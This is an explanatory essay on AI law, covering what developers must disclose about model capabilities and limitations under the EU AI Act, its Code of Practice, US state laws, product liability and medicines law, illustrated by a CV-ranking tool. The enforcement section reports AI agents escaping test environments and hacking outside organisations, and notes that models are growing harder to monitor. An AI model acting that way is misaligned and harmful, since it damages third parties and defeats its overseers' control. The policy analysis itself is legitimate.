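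Mistakes can also make a model look better than it is, for example if an expert and a model make the same error and the grader counts the answer as correct. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong will not reveal this. Kelly and colleagues had another AI model audit the answers marked wrong, and it flagged 3% of them, or about 0.3% of all answers, as possibly correct or defensible. Answers mistakenly marked wrong therefore probably explain little of the gap between ceiling and floor.

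### What the developer can state and what the customer has to measure

Some limitations are firm because the developer set them itself, such as the longest input the model accepts or the date when its training data ends. A measured error rate is also firm, provided that the developer describes the test and has checked the answer key. The small firm with the CV tool still has to find out what each of these means for its own product:

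| Limitation | What the developer can state | What the small firm has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Input size | The longest input the model accepts | Whether the ranking stays accurate when the tool submits 50 CVs at once |
| Training cut-off | The date when the training data ends | Whether its search tool finds correct information about newer qualifications |
| Error rate | The result for a given version, reasoning setting and set of questions | The rate with its own prompt and its customers' CVs |
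| Unmentioned obstacles | The rate with and without extra instructions | Whether its tool alerts the recruiter when it cannot open a CV |

A developer's error rates are most useful if it reports them separately for different conditions. Suppose a model misreads employment dates in 1% of typed CVs and 10% of scanned ones. If scans make up 10% of the developer's test, the overall error rate is 1.9%. If they make up 80% of the CVs that customers of a firm using the model receive, the firm will see an error rate of 8.2%, more than four times as high. The firm could predict this from the two separate rates but not from the overall rate, although it would still have to check that its customers' scans are about as legible as the developer's.

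## What does EU law require developers to disclose?

The AI Act requires developers to give downstream providers enough information to gain a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations, whether intended or not. The Act also lists the minimum this information must contain, beginning with the tasks the model is intended to perform, but the list includes no test results. A developer could therefore provide every item and still leave the small firm with the CV tool knowing almost nothing about how the model ranks applicants.

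### An open standard with a list attached

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, Article 53(1)(b) requires developers to keep their documentation for downstream providers up to date and to ensure that it enables these companies to meet their own obligations under the Act. The documentation must contain, "at a minimum", the items in Annex XII.

The duty to provide a good understanding is an open standard, which sets out what readers should be able to learn and leaves the developer to decide what to write. The developer does not have to explain everything, because a good understanding is less than a complete one. But, as in the December 2023 draft, nothing limits the duty to capabilities that the developer intended. How much the developer must explain also depends on the reader, because a company that uses the model to rank job applicants has far more legal obligations than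 one that uses it to write birthday poems.

Annex XII is a checklist. According to the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, the documentation must cover at least:

- the tasks the model "is intended to perform", and the kinds of AI system into which it can be integrated
- the acceptable use policy, the licence, the release date and the methods of distribution
- the architecture and the number of parameters
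- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the software, tools and instructions that a company needs to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the data for training, testing and validation, and how the developer curated it.

A developer could provide all of this information without reporting any error rates or known biases. The closest item to a limitation is the maximum input size. The word "intended" appears only in the first item, where it applies to just one half. The other half covers the systems into which the model *can* be integrated, which depends on what is possible rather than on what the developer intended.

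The standard and the list are compatible if the list is a minimum. Suppose a developer covers the first item in the annex by giving translation, programming and customer support as its model's intended tasks. If the developer also knows that the model marks down CVs with career gaps, and that some of its customers build hiring tools, those customers do not yet have a good understanding of the model's limitations. Because the list applies "at a minimum", completing it does not by itself meet the standard.

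A developer might reply that Annex XII is the legislators' own account of what a good understanding requires. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives this some support, since its description of the documentation follows the annex closely and mentions no test results. But on this reading the open standard would add nothing to the list, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a law redundant. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Article 53 allows the Commission to amend both annexes as technology develops, so it could reduce the uncertainty by, for example, adding an item on known failures.

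The Act does not define what it means for a *model* to be intended for a task. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that "intended purpose" is defined only for AI systems. The legal term therefore applies to a CV ranker but not to the model underneath it.

### Trade secrets and open models

The duty to inform downstream providers applies "without prejudice" to intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, which means Article 53 does not override the laws that protect them. A developer could probably use this clause to withhold the exact mixture of its training data or the details of how it filters that data.

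It is less clear whether a developer could withhold a bad test result. Under the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets, information counts as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A list of a model's failures might meet this test, since competitors could use it in their sales pitches. But a developer can usually describe a failure, such as giving lower scores to CVs with a two-year career gap, without revealing anything about how it built the model. Article 53 also applies confidentiality obligations to information obtained under it, "including trade secrets", which suggests that the legislators expected developers to disclose some trade secrets.

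Developers of free and open-source models do not have to write documentation for downstream providers or authorities if they publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. This exemption does not cover the most capable models. If the small firm builds its tool on a smaller open model, it can inspect and modify the model freely, but Article 53 gives it no right to an explanation from the developer.

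### What authorities and employers receive

Authorities can request a second set of documentation, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*. Its first section applies to all developers and, like the list for customers, begins with the tasks the model is intended to perform. It covers the development process in much more detail, including what the developer designed the model to optimise for, how it looked for biases in the data, and how much computation and energy it used. Article 53 adds the testing process and "the results of its evaluation", so authorities can request test results that are not on the list for customers.

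A second section, which applies only to the most capable models, requires developers to describe their evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and "the methodology on the identification of limitations". Neither annex mentions limitations anywhere else, and neither has an item on capabilities.

Article 13 governs the next step in the chain, from the provider of a high-risk AI system to its deployers. In the running example, the small firm owes this information to the employers who buy its tool. The European Commission's *Article 13* page shows how much more specific this duty is. The instructions must include:

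- the accuracy that the firm has tested and that employers can expect
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect this accuracy
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse"
- when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

| Recipient | Rule | What it covers on capabilities and limitations | Where intention comes in |
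|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream providers | Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | A good understanding of both, with no listed test results | One listed item |
| Authorities, for any model | Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI, Section 1 | Evaluation results, and methods for detecting bias in data | One listed item |
| Authorities, for the most capable models | Annex XI, Section 2 | Also evaluation strategies, metrics and the method for finding limitations | Nowhere in this section |
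| Deployers of high-risk systems | Article 13 | Accuracy, foreseeable problems and results for particular groups | The system's intended purpose, plus foreseeable misuse |

Article 13 concerns a system's "capabilities and limitations of performance", and the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Article 53 concerns a model's "capabilities and limitations" and leaves out "of performance". Legislators had a phrase that tied information to an intended purpose and did not use it for models, which is decent evidence against reading the word "intended" into Article 53. It is not conclusive, because negotiators wrote the two articles at different times and may not have compared them.

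The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 13 or Article 53. The Commission's website labels every passage that the Omnibus added or altered, and neither article has a label. The Omnibus mainly affects the small firm by delaying its own duties to employers until December 2027. The firm already has a right to information from the developer. Developers of the most capable models must still evaluate them, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (31 July 2026).

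### What the Code of Practice adds

Most large developers rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. It does not list Meta, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies that have not signed must still obey Article 53, but they have to use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply.

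Oliver and Bommasani led the working group that wrote the Transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter centres on the Model Documentation Form. Signatories commit to documenting at least everything in the form when they release a model, updating the documentation when something relevant changes, and keeping old versions for ten years after the model's release.

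In the form's "Intended uses" field, a developer may describe either the uses it intends, such as translation, programming assistance and scheduling, or the uses it restricts or prohibits. The recommended length is 200 words in both cases. A developer could therefore write only that customers must not use the model for medical diagnosis or covert surveillance, without stating what the model is for. That is hard to reconcile with Annex XII, where the first item is the tasks the model is intended to perform. The next field, on types of AI system, offers a similar choice between systems that can include the model and systems that should not.

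Even a list of intended uses reveals little about the model's abilities. One of the form's examples is "data analysis", and a customer can't learn from that how often the model gets a percentage wrong. The form requires less here than Lewiatan was prepared to accept, since a duty to disclose intended *capabilities* would at least require the developer to describe some capabilities.

The rest of the form has no field for capabilities, limitations, test results, error rates or known failures. The nearest entries are the maximum sizes of inputs and outputs, the restricted uses and, for authorities only, the methods for reducing bias in the training data. The lack of a field for test results is odd because Article 53 explicitly requires developers to record evaluation results for authorities. Developers of the most capable models report these results under the Code's Safety and Security chapter,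 but the Code has no equivalent place for other developers to report them.

Measure 1.2 returns to the open standard for information outside the form. It commits model providers to give downstream providers, on request and normally within 14 days, the information they need to comply with the Act or to understand the model's capabilities and limitations "relevant for its integration" into their own AI systems. The same protection for trade secrets applies.

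Relevance therefore depends on the product the customer is building. Once the small firm writes that it is building a CV ranker, the developer cannot refuse to answer on the grounds that it never had hiring in mind.

The measure still has two weaknesses. First, the firm has to know what to ask. It would probably ask about gender, but it might never think to ask about career gaps, even if the developer had already seen that problem. Second, the measure lets the developer wait for a request, which Article 53 does not permit. A developer that withholds an important known limitation until somebody asks is arguably following the Code but breaking the law. The chapter allows for this possibility, since it states that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

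Measure 1.2 also leaves unclear whether a developer must run a new test to answer a question. "Additional information" most naturally means information the developer already has, so a developer that has never tested its model on CVs could probably reply within the 14 days that it has no results. The firm would learn something useful from that reply, but not how the model behaves.

### What the most capable models require

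The stricter rules for models "with systemic risk" apply to a model if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to have such capabilities. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes the definition of systemic risk, which extends to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

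A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. The developer can argue that its model lacks these capabilities, but testing can never fully prove that a model cannot do something. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the models' development, release or use.

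The Safety and Security chapter of the Code spells out this duty. Signatories must test with state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating the model and matches what realistic attackers could achieve. They also run open-ended tests to look for unexpected behaviours and the limits of the model's capabilities. A signatory has to test for offensive cyber capabilities and report the results, so the duty would cover Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits whether or not Anthropic had intended it.

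This comes close to a discoverable scope, but only for certain subjects and mainly for one audience. Signatories always have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also have to consider whether the model creates other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. If thousands of employers used the same biased model, the bias might count as a systemic risk. But a developer could reasonably conclude that it does not, and would then have no duty under Article 55 to test for it.

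Signatories report mainly to the AI Office. Their report describes the model's capabilities and propensities, which the Transparency form does not. The small firm has no right to this report. Signatories need to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, although many developers choose to publish long system cards anyway.

### The Commission's new powers

The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Developers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a firm that builds on an older model may still be waiting for the model's documentation.

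The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the legal newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine only developers that acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that could not have discovered a limitation with reasonable care should therefore be safe from a fine for failing to disclose it.

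Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can also demand a developer's documentation or "any additional information" it needs to check compliance, and it can fine the developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For example, an official could ask whether the developer's staff have ever seen the model mark down CVs for career gaps, and the developer could not lawfully reply with only a list of intended uses.

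If documents are not enough, the European Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets the Commission demand access to the model's parameters, and as much access as the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the officials are testing. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

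Downstream providers can complain to the Commission that a developer has broken Articles 53 to 55, using a form the Commission published on 31 July 2026. The small firm would have to explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give reasons for its complaint, ideally with supporting documents. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones, which may put off a company whose only product depends on the developer's goodwill. If the Commission opens proceedings after a complaint and later decides to close them, it must first let the complainant comment.

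### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

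The next requests followed two incidents in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's gained access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

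According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026).

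The cases may depend on whether the Act applies to testing before release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives some support to this view because it explicitly covers risks that stem from a model's development. And when an agent attacks real organisations over the internet, the test is arguably taking place in real-world conditions, even if its developer did not plan that.

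The answer also affects disclosure, because developers learn much of what they know about a model before release. The exemption probably does not let a developer leave those findings out of its documentation. Once the model is on the market, Article 53 requires documentation that gives a good understanding of it, and does not distinguish between findings made before release and those made after.

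The publicly known enforcement actions concern security, incidents and copyright. No reported case concerns whether a developer gave a downstream provider a good enough understanding of a model, so developers have no precedent to follow. The Commission may also lack the staff to pursue many such cases. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other groups have since complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

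### How the rules apply to the CV tool

If the small firm builds on a commercial model whose developer has signed the Code, what the developer must tell the firm depends mostly on what the developer knows.

If the developer advertises the model for hiring and has tested it on CVs, a good understanding of the model includes the test results, even though Annex XII does not list them. The developer might protect some details of its method as trade secrets, but it would struggle to justify withholding the error rates.

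The developer should disclose the penalty for career gaps even if an engineer found it by accident. It is a limitation of the model, and the firm needs to know about it to give employers accurate instructions under Article 13. The developer's best defence would be that it could not tell which of its many observations would matter to which customers. That defence is reasonable for a stray remark in an engineer's notes, but not once the firm has described its product and asked about relevant limitations.

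If the developer never tested the model on CVs, the firm probably has no claim. Article 53 arguably requires some testing, because nobody can give customers a good understanding of a model without investigating it first. A developer that had run no tests at all would then probably be in breach. But a duty to test for one particular use is hard to derive, because in December 2023 the negotiators removed a general duty to evaluate ordinary models. Even for the most capable models, Article 55 would require such a test only if biased hiring counted as a systemic risk.

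If somebody discovers three years after a model's release that it can infer illnesses from an applicant's writing style, the developer has not broken the law by failing to mention this at release. But the developer has to keep its documentation up to date, so it should add this capability when it learns of the discovery.

For ordinary models, the law comes closest to requiring a known scope, limited to what is relevant to the customer's product. For the most capable models, it also requires a discoverable scope for systemic risks, mainly for the benefit of the AI Office. No part of the Act requires a complete scope. In practice, a firm that receives only the standard form gets something closer to an intended scope, or possibly less if the developer has listed only prohibited uses.

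The duty to discover how the model treats applicants falls mostly on the small firm. From December 2027, its instructions to employers must cover foreseeable problems as well as known ones, so it cannot just pass on what the developer noticed. Its contract may help, because once the high-risk rules apply, Article 25 requires the supplier of a component to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The AI Office's voluntary model terms for these contracts must be free of charge, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. But a firm with a dozen employees has little power to negotiate with a large developer and may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

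The firm's most useful tool for now is a specific request under Measure 1.2, since a general request to describe the model's limitations may only get it a copy of the form. A good request would name the model version, describe the CV ranker, and ask whether the developer or any of its customers has seen the model score CVs differently by gender, age, ethnicity, disability or career history. If the developer does not reply within 14 days, the firm can attach the unanswered request to a complaint.

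## How do other laws treat what a maker does not know?

Most other laws require a maker to disclose what it knows about its product, and many also cover what it should have found out. None requires it to disclose what nobody could have known. The laws differ more on who pays when something nobody knew about causes harm.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes a model to be highly capable. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, shows that developers must publish a transparency report with each new model. The report must state the model's "intended uses", any general restrictions on use, and basic facts such as the release date and supported languages. It does not have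 to describe capabilities or limitations, so for everyday purposes California relies on the developer's statement of intended scope. That statement might cover almost any use, because the law defines a foundation model as one "designed for generality of output".

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition applies whether or not the developer intended the model to have these capabilities. But each developer writes its own framework for the assessments,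 and the law sets no minimum amount of testing, so the public learns only what the developer found.

SB 53 also excuses honest mistakes, but only reasonable ones. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were made "in good faith" and were "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent, and a user later finds a prompt that makes it do so. If the developer had tried hard to elicit the capability, with fine-tuning and a version of the model that does not refuse, its statement was wrong but probably reasonable. If it had asked only 50 simple questions and the model had refused them all, a court could find the statement unreasonable even if the developer sincerely believed it.

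New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states require developers to publish a transparency report with the release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York adopted California's revenue threshold and cut its maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's law, New York's gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so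 the department might be able to ask for more detail without a new law.

Neither law would do much for the small firm with the CV tool, because gender bias in hiring is not a catastrophic risk. The penalties do not compensate victims either. Someone harmed by an unforeseen capability would have to sue under ordinary liability law, and would bear the loss if the claim failed.

### Colorado's change from "reasonably foreseeable" to "known"

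Colorado passed two laws on automated decisions within two years, and in the second it deliberately narrowed what developers must disclose. Both cover hiring. The first was the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), and the second is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. Both require developers to inform deployers, but in different terms:

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
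|---|---|---|
| Uses to describe | "Reasonably foreseeable uses" | "Intended uses" |
| Uses to warn against | "Known harmful or inappropriate uses" | The same |
| Limitations | "Known or reasonably foreseeable limitations" | "Known limitations", including known risks |
| Testing | How the developer evaluated performance and efforts to reduce discrimination | No equivalent |
| Later discoveries | Report risks of discrimination to the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days | Notify deployers of changes to limitations "within a reasonable time" |

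The 2024 law covered risks that a developer could have discovered, including those it had not looked for. Researchers had repeatedly found gender bias when language models ranked CVs, so a developer selling a CV-ranking tool could hardly have called that risk unforeseeable, even if it had never tested the tool. The 2026 law covers only what the developer knows, so a developer that had run no tests could truthfully report that it knows of no bias.

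Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay the new law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave its starting date as 1 January 2027.

Intention also determines who has to disclose anything. The duty applies only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed its technology, or did something similar, to influence important decisions about people. A component's developer is exempt if another company built the component into such a product without the developer's actual knowledge. A foundation model developer whose terms of use forbid using the model for hiring would therefore probably owe the small firm no disclosure in Colorado, even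 if one of its engineers had seen the model mark down CVs with career gaps. It would have to disclose that behavior if it advertised the model to recruiters.

The firm itself would have to tell employers about the limitations it knows of. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require such disclosures to give deployers "a meaningful understanding and accurate expectations" of known limitations. In one of the draft's examples, a company much like the firm builds an application on other companies' language models and sells it. The company would have to obtain the model developers' documentation "to the extent possible" and pass it on to its customers. But that documentation might not exist, because the law may never have required the developers to write it.

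The draft is stricter about trade secrets than the EU's rules for models are. A developer that withholds information would have to cite its legal authority for doing so and still provide enough to meet the law's requirements without revealing the secret.

The state published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Its attorney general, who alone can enforce the disclosure duties, has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules. Until 2030, companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless they committed it knowingly or repeatedly.

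The rules on liability matter more to rejected applicants. They can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law, and courts divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. But the 2026 law makes a developer liable only for uses that the developer intended, documented, marketed or otherwise provided for. If an employer violates the developer's terms by using a general chatbot to rank applicants, only the employer faces the claim, whether or not anyone knew about the bias. Colorado left ordinary product liability law in place.

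### The G7 code

In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. It asks companies to report publicly on their systems' "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and does not limit this to intended uses. The reports should describe the company's evaluations, the results of its red-teaming, and significant limitations that affect where people can appropriately use the system.

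A company cannot easily name a model's inappropriate uses by considering only what it meant the model to do. If it knows that its model ranks men above equally qualified women, it should list hiring as an inappropriate use, or at least explain the problem. The code also recommends that companies try to learn more, through varied internal and external testing before release and attention to misuse afterwards.

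The code has no penalties and no rules on compensation. Companies can report how they apply it through a common questionnaire, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run since February 2025. The OECD publishes their answers.

### The duty to warn

In most US states, a maker's duty to provide instructions or warnings covers more than the risks it actually knew about. The American Law Institute's summary of product liability law treats a product as defective if the seller did not provide reasonable instructions or warnings that could have reduced "the foreseeable risks of harm."

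In 1973 a federal appeals court decided an important case concerning Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who had breathed asbestos dust for over thirty years. The court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert in its field, follow scientific discoveries, and test its products. A manufacturer is therefore responsible for what it could have discovered, and it gains nothing in court by avoiding research into its own products.

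The duty also covers foreseeable misuse. In 1975 Maryland's highest court considered the case of two teenagers who had poured cologne over a lit candle to scent it. The cologne caught fire and burned one of them. Its maker, Fabergé, argued that it could not have foreseen such an odd use, but the court upheld the jury's verdict against it. It was enough that the company could foresee that its highly flammable cologne might come near a flame in somebody's home. By the same reasoning, a model developer would not have to predict one firm's CV ranker in order to warn customers. It would only have to foresee that people would use the model to compare people, and know that models often do so unfairly. (These cases concern physical injuries, so a rejected applicant could not simply rely on them.)

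In 1982, in another asbestos case, New Jersey's supreme court held that a maker should pay for failing to warn of a danger even if nobody could have discovered it. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost through their prices, that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research, and that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have known decades earlier. Two years later, in a case about an antibiotic that had discoloured a child's teeth, the same court largely retreated. It held that liability does depend on what the manufacturer could have known, but that the manufacturer has to prove that the information was not available. In 1991 California's supreme court also limited the duty to warn to risks that were known or knowable with the best scientific knowledge of the time. In most states, injured people bear the loss from unknowable dangers.

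A maker may also have to warn customers after a sale. Under the American Law Institute's summary, a seller has this duty if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify the people to warn and reach them effectively, and has reason to think they don't already know. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. A developer that provides its model over the internet meets most of these conditions easily, because it has an account and an email address for every business customer. A developer that lets anyone download the parameters may have no idea who is using them.

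Germany's highest civil court extended this duty to combinations of products in 1986. A man had died on a Honda motorcycle fitted with another manufacturer's fairing, which could make the motorcycle unstable at high speed. The court held that Honda had to watch for dangers from common accessories as well as from the motorcycle itself. By this reasoning, the developer of a foundation model should investigate reports that popular tools make it fail.

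### Defects that science could not reveal

In the EU, people can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. These rules date from 1985, and the EU updated them in 2024 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*). National governments have until 9 December 2026 to put the new version, Directive 2024/2853, into national law. It explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after that date. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

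Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must take account of its "reasonably foreseeable use". According to the directive's introduction, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and a company cannot escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. A very long system card would therefore not protect the developer of a dangerous model.

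The maker has a defence, however, if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the *development risk defence*. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice explained that it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company knew or what was usual in its industry. A developer therefore could not rely on it if researchers elsewhere had already published a prompting technique that exposed the defect.

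Courts have disagreed about whether the defence covers defects that scientists know exist but cannot find in a particular item. In 2001 England's High Court heard claims from 114 people infected with hepatitis C through blood transfusions. For part of the relevant period, no test could show which bags of blood carried the virus, but doctors knew that some did. The judge held that the defence does not apply once the risk is known. In 1999 a court in Amsterdam had accepted the defence in a similar case about blood infected with HIV. Under the English ruling, a developer could not use the defence if a model invented a medical dose that injured a user, because language models are known to make things up sometimes, even if nobody could have predicted that particular answer.

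The new directive also extends the period during which a defect must have been undiscoverable for the defence to apply. That period now includes any time after release when the maker still controls the product, for example through updates. If someone published a way to reveal a dangerous defect in a model three years after its release, a developer that still ran the model on its own servers could no longer use the defence for later injuries.

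The directive lets countries exclude the defence under certain conditions. Finland and Luxembourg had done so for all products under the old rules, and Spain for food and medicines. Without the defence, the maker pays for harm from defects nobody could have known about. This is as close as any of these laws comes to a complete scope, but it requires the maker to pay, not to disclose. A legislature can require payment for an unforeseeable injury because the company pays after the injury happens, whereas a warning would have to come before it.

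None of this helps a job applicant rejected by a biased tool. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and according to its introduction, discrimination or purely financial loss does not trigger liability on its own. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue companies at fault, but later withdrew it. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split over the idea in October. For now, applicants must rely mainly on discrimination law, usually against the employer.

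### Medicines

Medicines law starts from intended use. A company applies for approval to sell a drug at a particular dose to treat a particular condition in particular patients, and regulators judge its benefits and risks for that use. The label is then based on the approval. If these were the only rules, a drug company would have something like an intended scope.

But doctors may prescribe a drug for other purposes (off-label use), and the company's duties continue when they do. EU law has required companies since 2012 to monitor side effects from both approved and off-label uses, and they must report serious suspected side effects within 15 days. American companies have the same deadline for reporting serious and unexpected side effects, however the patient was using the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a warning about an off-label use if doctors commonly prescribe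 the drug that way and the use carries a significant danger. Under FDA rules, a causal relationship "need not have been definitely established" before a warning goes on the label.

The FDA also distinguishes between intending a use and knowing about it. Since 2021, its rules have stated that a company does not intend an unapproved use of an approved drug merely because it knows that doctors prescribe the drug that way. The company has the same duty to report side effects from that use whether or not it intends the use.

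Monitoring is necessary because drug trials, like tests of a model, can miss rare harms, and they cover only the uses and combinations that someone chose to test. In the 1990s, American doctors often prescribed the weight-loss drugs fenfluramine and phentermine together. The FDA had approved each drug but never the combination. In 1997, doctors at the Mayo Clinic reported heart valve disease in 24 women who had taken both, and the makers of fenfluramine withdrew it within months.

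Patients generally bear the loss from side effects that nobody could have known about, but there are exceptions. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Germany made drug companies liable for harmful side effects even if science could not have revealed them, provided the patient used the drug as intended. It also required the companies to carry insurance or similar cover. In the United States, a small tax on each dose of many vaccines pays for a fund that compensates people for certain injuries without proof of fault, so vaccine buyers share the cost.

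### The regimes compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. Its last column gives the usual result, since national and state laws vary.

| Regime and status | Operative words | Scope | Who bears the loss from what nobody knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | "Intended uses", plus summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Intended for ordinary uses, known for catastrophic risks | Left to ordinary liability law |
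| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Left to ordinary liability law |
| Colorado's 2024 law, repealed before it took effect | "Known or reasonably foreseeable limitations" | Discoverable | Left to existing law |
| Colorado's 2026 law, from 1 January 2027 | "Known limitations" | Known, but only for products sold for important decisions | For discrimination, mainly the deployer; the developer may share it for intended uses |
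| G7 code, voluntary | "Capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | Known, with testing encouraged | Not covered |
| American duty to warn, established law | "Foreseeable risks of harm" | Discoverable, including foreseeable misuse | The injured person in most states |
| EU Directive 2024/2853, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | "Reasonably foreseeable use" and the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" | No general disclosure duty; liability for whatever the best accessible knowledge could reveal | The injured person, or the maker where a country excludes the defence |
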